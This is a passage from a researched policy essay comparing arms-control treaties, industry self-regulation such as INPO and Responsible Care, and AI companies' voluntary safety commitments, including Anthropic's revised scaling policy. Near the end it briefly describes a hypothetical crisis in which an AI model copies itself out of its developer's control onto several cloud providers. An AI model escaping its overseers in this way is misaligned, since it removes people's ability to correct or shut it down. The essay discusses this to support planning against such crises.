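| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dozens of states with the means to build a bomb | Usually at declared sites, less often at secret ones | Very high for a threatened state | Alliances for security, civilian reactors for power | Within months or years |
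| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states with modern laboratories | Rarely | Uncertain, because the weapons are hard to control | Other weapons | Within days of an escape |
| Kyoto and Paris | A few large emitters | Mostly | Modest for many, high for fuel exporters | Improving | Over decades |
| Frontier AI | A few companies, mainly in the United States and China | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Possibly a decisive lead | None known for the most capable systems | Perhaps within months |

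Four cases can't show which of these features matters most, because several of them occur together. In the Montreal Protocol, for instance, cheating brought little benefit, other countries could eventually detect it, and they had time to respond. But governments went to great lengths to cheat on the nuclear and biological treaties, where they thought a weapon might decide their security.

An AI treaty would have the advantage of involving few important actors. Its main disadvantages would be how much a state could gain by cheating and how fast AI develops. Finke puts the American lead over Chinese models at about seven months, and reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for more than a decade after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. If cheating on an AI agreement stayed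 hidden for even one year, it could erase the American lead or more than double it, depending on which side cheated. Retaliation would then come too late to be much of a deterrent.

### Which precedents experts use for AI

Experts on AI policy draw lessons most often from the nuclear case. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These works tend to reject "arms race" as a description of all AI competition, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a single type of weapon.

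The best-known proposal is an "IAEA for AI", modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most analyses of it in Hatz's review stress its limits. Software is harder to track than uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Private companies lead the field, institutions may move too slowly, and the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement. People also don't agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima. Finke thinks that agreement made intrusive inspections acceptable. As an example of how serious the nuclear danger seemed, Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

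Several researchers compare advanced chips with uranium, since chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear verification, thinks a focus on hardware could make AI verification about as manageable as past nuclear verification. But Girish Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on computing power, point out that chips emit no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. Released model weights also have no nuclear equivalent.

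Other papers are more pessimistic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, while no method reliably detects whether an AI system will do harm. *The Tragedy of Productivity* ranks AI as harder to control than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons on every dimension it compares. It argues that restrictions on military AI cannot be verified because civilian and military research are the same.

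This comparison makes the older cases look easier than they were. It lists chemical and biological weapons as verifiable because outsiders can observe the facilities, but that was not enough to expose the Soviet programme. Outsiders cannot tell what a training run is for, but a limit on the size of all training runs would apply regardless of their purpose.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model alongside the NPT. The convention's inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants as well as weapons sites, which shows that governments can open a commercial industry to international inspection. By 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons, so the convention, like the NPT, is weak when a member hides something and has a powerful ally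 on the Security Council.

Researchers also draw warnings from the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to object in the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. They think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. By this reasoning, the United States and China must see collective restraint on AI as in their own interest before they will agree to it.

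The Montreal Protocol is the more hopeful model. Grey and Segerie attribute its success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for developing countries. They think AI is harder because it moves faster, involves more varied actors and has more immediate effects on competition. The protocol's trade restrictions may carry over to AI best, because they depend on outsiders wanting something that members control. Companies, unlike armies, can move to countries outside the agreement, and they might do so if the rules are strict. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think their finding about inspections should make people less certain that companies will move, though they don't rule it out.

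Negotiators might also save time by drafting AI treaties before a crisis, so that governments can adopt them quickly after it. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends this and points out that a draft of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to a group of powerful greenhouse gases, was ready years before governments could agree on it. Early drafting can help only if the world can recover from the first serious crisis.

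## The record of self-regulation by scientists and industries

Scientists and companies that promise to restrain themselves usually do so under a government that could step in. When they keep a promise, it is therefore hard to tell whether they did so because they believed in it or because the government could have forced them to.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses.

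In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with a scheme that required stronger containment for experiments that seemed riskier. The strongest containment included using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed that nobody should yet attempt the most dangerous experiments.

Neither the letter nor the meeting set any penalties. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded much of American biology, and in June 1976 it issued guidelines, based on the Asilomar scheme, that bound every institution it funded. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke these guidelines in 1980 when he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his department. Companies that took no NIH money could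 ignore the guidelines, although most said they would follow them. Congress considered bills to bind everyone but passed none.

No breach of the seven-month pause came to light. It is much harder to say whether the pause prevented any harm, because the feared infections never appeared and the NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years. The case is good evidence that researchers can stop for a few months when few laboratories have a technique and nobody has yet built a business on it. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, would have to stop work that already earns them billions of dollars.

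### Gene-edited babies

Biologists tried something similar when new tools made it easy to edit the DNA of human embryos, a change that later generations inherit. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to make a baby from an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

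The declaration failed to stop him because he needed the cooperation of only a small team and a clinic. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans. Some objected privately, but none spoke out publicly, and there was no obvious body to tell.

The norm did shape what happened next. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. A Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, announced in 2019 that he wanted to do similar work, but held back after Russia's health ministry called it premature. A norm without an enforcer can still guide courts and ministries in deciding what to punish, but in this case they acted only after the children had been born.

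### Responsible Care

The chemical industry made a more ambitious attempt to set permanent rules for competing companies. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian producers launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash compared such codes across industries and found that trade associations impose them only where the public and government see an industry as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

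Members accepted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed procedures a company should have but set no limit on its pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could use less office paper and so meet the requirement to keep reducing waste. Each company assessed its own progress. The association could expel members, but at the time of their study it had never done so for breaking the codes, and competition law limited its other penalties.

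King and Lenox compared members with non-members using the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those they expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members in 1990, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for permanent differences between companies, but that test relied on companies that joined or left, and few did in those years. King and Lenox found no evidence in any of their tests that membership helped. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, and non-members improved faster after the programme began than before, perhaps because the programme drew attention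 to them.

These comparisons have a weakness, because companies chose whether to join. If those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, corrected for this by using reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might push its owner to join, which would also bring the owner's Louisiana plant into the programme, though nothing had changed there. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, which would cancel about four years of the industry's usual progress.

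The size of that effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no change on average in most tests and increases of 7–9% in some. We can be fairly confident that the programme didn't reduce pollution, but less confident that it made pollution worse.

It does seem to have reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave an estimate of 0.66, so the size of this effect is uncertain too. The same codes may have worked for accidents and not for routine emissions because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and gets into the news, while emissions mostly harm other people.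 A code for AI companies might likewise do more to prevent visible failures than to reduce a small chance of catastrophe for everyone.

Many critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. An auditor can only check what a code asks for, and a plant can have every required procedure in place without polluting less. Likewise, an AI company could pass an audit by following a weak safety framework without reducing the risks from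 its AI.

King and Lenox suggest another reason for the disappointing results. Fishers who overfish end up with smaller catches, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's reputation. A trade association can protect that reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear utilities also shared a reputation, and they had more to lose. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", because one more accident might close all their plants. Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, from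 this idea and judged the institute a surprising success.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry. Around 2010, the institute sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites for two weeks every two years. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so its inspectors knew as much as the people they inspected, which is often not true of government inspectors.

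INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. A 5 led to a shutdown, but no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Once a year, INPO's president showed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 utilities at a private meeting, where any executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a chief executive who called this "management by embarrassment".

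The written reports were confidential. INPO had at first sent them to the whole industry, and its inspectors worded them so carefully that their criticisms were much weaker. According to James Ellis, a former head of INPO with an interest in defending its methods, the inspectors wrote more candidly once only the plant's owner received the reports. If the same holds for AI, evaluators who have to publish everything may write blander reports, and it could be better to give rival companies the grades and keep the details private.

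Poor grades also cost utilities money. The utilities insured their plants against damage through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considered INPO's grades when setting premiums and charged better plants less. Any utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and none ever left.

INPO's peer pressure was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that could close a plant. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including employees asleep on the job. The managers resisted through several more inspections, a stern letter and private meetings. They gave way only after the NRC ordered a shutdown and an INPO panel condemned their plan to restart. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure alone had failed for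 years, although the NRC might not have acted without the inspectors' findings.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors improved. Taylor and Wolak report that they produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010. The chance of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island, especially at plants that had been the least reliable. The country had had no other major nuclear accident by 2012, when they wrote.

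It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC also changed its own oversight after the accident, larger companies took over many plants and ran them in a standard way, and new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping their reactors running. Researchers could compare chemical companies that joined Responsible Care with companies that didn't, but they can't do the same for INPO because every utility joined. The evidence that INPO worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care didn't.

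The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has also questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it, and has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage.

The utilities had an advantage over AI companies because they hardly competed. Regulators set their prices, so a utility gained little by cutting corners. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing as more plants sold power on open markets. A nuclear plant spends about $15 to produce a megawatt-hour that usually sells for $50 to $60, but in Texas in 2011 the price reached $3,000. At that price a plant earns roughly 75 times its usual margin, so an owner with a safety concern has a strong reason to delay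 shutting down. An AI company with a commercially valuable model may face that temptation all the time.

### Insurers as private regulators

Some researchers think insurers could do for frontier AI part of what the mutual did for nuclear plants. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance reduces harm. Insurance can increase harm because people who are covered have less reason to take care, but insurers can counteract this by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, or refusing to cover anyone who ignores a safety code. Trout thinks insurance has the most potential to reduce harm where companies would otherwise take too little care, such as when a disaster would cost more than they could pay.

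Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. A precaution that costs $300 million would halve that chance, saving society $500 million a year on average. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss would fall by only $50 million, and it doesn't take the precaution. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the company would save more than the precaution costs.

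This works only if the insurer can pay out and can tell that the precaution halves the risk. Trout doesn't expect a suitable market to appear by itself. He proposes a law requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses. Ideally they would do so through a specialised mutual that they owned together. The law would forbid a company to insure only with its own subsidiary. Because the members of a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, they would have a financial reason to inspect each other.

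Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it didn't fund the research. He acknowledges sceptics such as the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who have collected cases in which insurers underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. The nuclear precedent is also limited. The mutual whose premiums followed INPO's grades covered damage to the owners' own plants and lost production, while a separate law capped what the owners would owe the public. Insurers of AI companies would have to price harm to everyone else, with no record of past catastrophes to guide them. No insurer could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that some AI researchers fear.

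### Internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no power to make anyone use them. Its basic standards are still used worldwide, because a computer that doesn't follow them can't communicate with the rest.

Suppose adopting a standard takes a network effort equal to 3 units of benefit, and each other network it can then reach brings 0.1 units. Adopting is worthwhile once more than 30 others have done so, and after that nobody needs to persuade or threaten the rest. As in a stag hunt, the difficulty is getting enough participants to start. The internet had help from an authority at this stage. The US Department of Defense, which ran the internet's forerunner, told everyone on it to switch to today's basic protocol by January 1983.

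Security fixes often lack this incentive. Attackers can overwhelm a website with traffic that carries false return addresses, which hide its source. A network can block such traffic before it leaves, and in 2000 engineers recommended that all networks do so. But the filter protects only other networks, so unlike a protocol, it doesn't become more worthwhile to install as more networks adopt it. Nearly two decades later, about a quarter of the networks that researchers tested still let forged traffic out.

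A security measure can spread quickly if somebody penalizes those who don't adopt it. For years most websites didn't encrypt their traffic. Then a non-profit began to give away the certificates that encryption requires, and in 2018 Google's Chrome browser started to label unencrypted sites "not secure". The share of pages that Chrome users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about half in early 2017 to more than 90% within a few years. Google had no legal authority over websites, but it controlled something their owners needed. Cloud providers and chip makers could put similar pressure on many AI developers.

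Most AI safety measures are more like the filter than the protocol, because a model works with everyone else's software even if nobody has tested it for dangerous abilities.

### When self-regulation worked

| Case | Did members share a reputation? | Could they inspect each other? | Who could punish a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly, through published work | The NIH, from 1976 | The pause held |
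| Gene editing | Yes | No | Courts, afterwards | One scientist ignored the norm |
| Responsible Care | Yes | No, and outside checks came late | The association, in theory | Fewer accidents, no less pollution |
| INPO | Yes | Yes, every two years | Peers, the insurer and the NRC | Much better performance, partly for other reasons |
| Internet protocols | Hardly mattered | Yes, since connections fail | Nobody needed to | Nearly universal |
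| Filters for forged traffic | No | Rarely | Mostly nobody | Patchy |

Apart from the internet protocols, which almost enforce themselves, self-regulation did best where members shared a reputation, could see what the others were doing and faced a state that would act if they didn't. Five or six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, but a shared reputation was clearly not enough for the chemical companies. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King similarly wrote that effective programmes draw on the threat of government regulation or on pressure from campaign groups, and that they often use third parties to check compliance.

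Companies' behavior also seems to depend on whether a threat falls on the whole industry or only on the careless company. Suppose an industry has 160 companies, about as many as belonged to the chemical association, and each would lose 10 if the government passed a strict new law. Being careful costs a company 1. If one careless company raises the chance of the law by one percentage point, its own expected loss is only 0.1, so it saves money by leaving the others to protect the industry's reputation. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) identifies this kind of free riding as a central difficulty. Now suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of catching a careless company and can impose the loss of 10 on that company alone. The expected loss from carelessness is then 2, which is more than the cost of being careful, so the company takes care.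 Chemical companies mostly faced the industry-wide threat, while the owners of Peach Bottom faced a threat aimed at them alone.

Self-regulation has also gone badly wrong when a government relied on it in place of its own oversight. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill gives two American examples. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" when he ended it in 2008. Regulators also let power companies manage toxic coal ash under a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

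Frontier developers meet the first condition fairly well. Trout expects an AI accident comparable to Three Mile Island to damage the whole industry's reputation. Customers can't easily tell a safe model from an unsafe one, as Askell and colleagues point out, so they may blame every developer for one company's failure. But the same difficulty also lets a careless company benefit from the others' good reputation.

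AI companies mostly don't inspect one another, though embedded evaluators could do some of this work. The oil industry's objections to copying INPO apply to AI too. Companies that use different technologies fear that inspectors will carry secrets to their competitors, and they want assurance that joint safety work won't break competition law. Nuclear utilities had fewer secrets to protect because their reactors used a few well-known designs.

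The largest difference is that INPO's inspectors could turn to an agency that already licensed every reactor and could close any of them. No agency in the United States licenses frontier models. If an AI institute found problems at a company as serious as those at Peach Bottom, it could embarrass the company's executives, but it would have no such regulator to turn to if they refused to act.

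## How far AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

AI companies made their first broad set of safety promises in July 2023, when the White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government set no penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who find weaknesses. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

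At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Chinese, Korean and French ones, went further, and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would say which risks the company considered intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If the company couldn't do this for a model, it would not develop or deploy it. At the time of the Paris summit, Anthropic welcomed these promises but asked governments to enforce transparency about the plans.

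In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks of this kind in March 2026. If their count is complete, at least four of the Seoul signatories had published no such framework a year after the deadline.

### If a model can do this, then add that safeguard

Most of the frameworks consist of if-then promises. If a model reaches a certain capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of these frameworks, groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the level 3 safeguards (ASL-3). These include classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and stronger protection of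 the model's weights. OpenAI has similar thresholds called "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels".

This form lets people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous still agree on what to do if it does. But deciding whether a model has reached the threshold is harder than the companies expected. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies, including a laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

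The company also decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold, and it pays for the safeguards if it decides that the model has.

### What the White House signatories could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. They searched what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found evidence. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 76% of the time. This is not very high, since two people scoring by coin flip would agree half of the time. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

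The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. Half of them make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark, but the other half still averaged 84%. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also promotes their products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, or that their tests covered every risk on the White House list.

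The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and a company may have good reason to keep its security measures secret, so a zero doesn't show that a company leaves its weights unguarded. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably disclose more.

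The scores therefore measure what companies can show, not everything they do. They may be too low because, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. They may also be too high because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company undermined it elsewhere. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms hides child abuse from investigators.

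Outsiders also can't see whether a worrying test result ever delayed a release, or whether a company follows its own procedures. After a year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These lapses were small, but hardly anyone outside the company could have discovered them.

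### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades safety practice in general, including practices that companies never promised. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The table shows some of their grades beside the White House scores.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Index grade, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety |
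|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | F |

Z.ai, xAI and Mistral did sign in Seoul, where the main promise was to publish a good framework, but none got higher than a D for its framework. All nine companies did poorly on existential safety, which concerns keeping control of much more powerful systems.

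Eight of the companies had grades from the previous edition, in December 2025. Four of those grades had since fallen and only Meta's had risen, though the grades may depend partly on who sat on the panel. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary measures fall short. But it publishes its evidence, and the Index has brought some information into the open. Five leading companies first answered the survey for the December edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025).

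The reviewers' most serious finding in July was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

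Anthropic's case is the best documented of the four, and it is close to a direct test of whether one developer can keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage when its rivals don't do the same. Under its original policy, Anthropic would not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. This implied that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind, even if its rivals carried on.

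The pledge always included an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the footnotes. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second extended this to cases where any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But many people thought the pledge was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

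Anthropic kept the first demanding part of the policy. In May 2025 it could no longer show that the biological risk from its newest model was low, so it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. He says the work needed help from busy people in many departments, who gave it priority because the goal was public. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and led the later rewrite of the policy, so he is not neutral, but he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Also in May 2025, Anthropic made ASL-3 easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to stop.

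The next levels would have been far more demanding. People generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone. It now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, in only two situations:

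- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

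Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic would lose the most from a pause in that case, and most models of AI races suggest that this case is also the most dangerous.

The second promise resembles the conditional pledges in the model by Han and colleagues, in which players act safely only with others who make the same pledge. If every developer made this promise, two outcomes would be stable, as in a stag hunt. Either all of them would have strong safeguards and each would have to keep up with the rest, or none would and nobody would have to do anything. To reach the safer outcome, some developer would have to adopt strong safeguards first and prove to the others that it had.

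### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on all developers. If the careful ones paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. It also blames a political climate that favoured growth over regulation, and the ambiguous thresholds, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

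Karnofsky adds that the old pledge distorted the company's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have done Anthropic great damage, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it hadn't crossed one. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. But on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, while admitting that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. The rewritten policy, Version 3.0, dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one.

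He also denies that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because some of them would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would too, so his objection holds only if these companies would also turn down a joint pause, which would make the game a deadlock.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the changes at all four companies "moving goalposts". Williams and Freund were also critical at first. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promise without anything to make up for it. They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

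They came round to a more favourable view, especially because Anthropic also began to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that only its staff use. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. Losing the pledge worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust that helps oversee the company the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

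Williams and Freund feared that other companies would follow Anthropic's example, but it is hard to say whether any did. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic didn't technically break its pledge to pause, because the condition for a pause never arose. It kept another promise whose burden it described as reasonable, but withdrew the pause pledge, under which it might have lost its place among the leading companies, before anyone could see whether it would follow through. Rivals and governments should probably expect the same of any promise a company can rewrite by itself, so such a promise gives them little reason to hold back.

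### What the companies have shared

Companies have found it easier to share knowledge than to restrain themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on implementing safety frameworks and helps fund outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The forum is a coordinating body and can't compel its members to act.

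Its six members averaged 74% in the study by Wang and colleagues, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The six are also the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments, minus Inflection, which scored 37%. The difference doesn't show that membership helps, because the members are the largest developers and those most committed to safety work, and either their size or that commitment could explain it.

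In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published the results. This was a small step towards the peer inspections of the nuclear industry, but the companies did not inspect each other's unreleased models or security.

Published methods have also spread. Anthropic described how its classifiers work and reports that some other companies now screen for biological weapons in a similar way. Six of the eight White House signatories that make audio or image models sit on the steering committee of a group that writes a common standard for labelling content. Like an internet protocol, such a standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, which may be one reason these companies kept their promise on labelling better than their other promises.

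### Nobody has agreed what to do after a failure

Almost all of this work aims to prevent a disaster. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies have neglected to plan how they would respond together if prevention failed. Examples include a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, which makes it unclear how dangerous it is, and a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems. The frameworks contain no clear triggers or procedures for such cases, so companies, cloud providers and governments would be discussing them for the first time during the crisis.

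The gap matters because a response can depend on the slowest participant. If a runaway model has copies at five cloud providers and four of them shut their copies down within an hour, the fifth copy can keep running.

Mengesha explains the neglect as a public goods problem. Preparedness benefits everybody, but the company that prepares has to slow down or keep staff and equipment in reserve. Managers also like to keep options that a written plan would rule out. Other fields have partly solved this problem in advance. For example, the International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and nuclear regulators share a scale for describing accidents, so they don't have to argue about how to describe one while it is happening.

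He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, for which an independent panel would describe possible crises. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every crisis that concerned them, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and the participants would practise them. In the example of the five cloud providers, the registry would show beforehand that one had no plan, or that each was waiting for another to raise the alarm.

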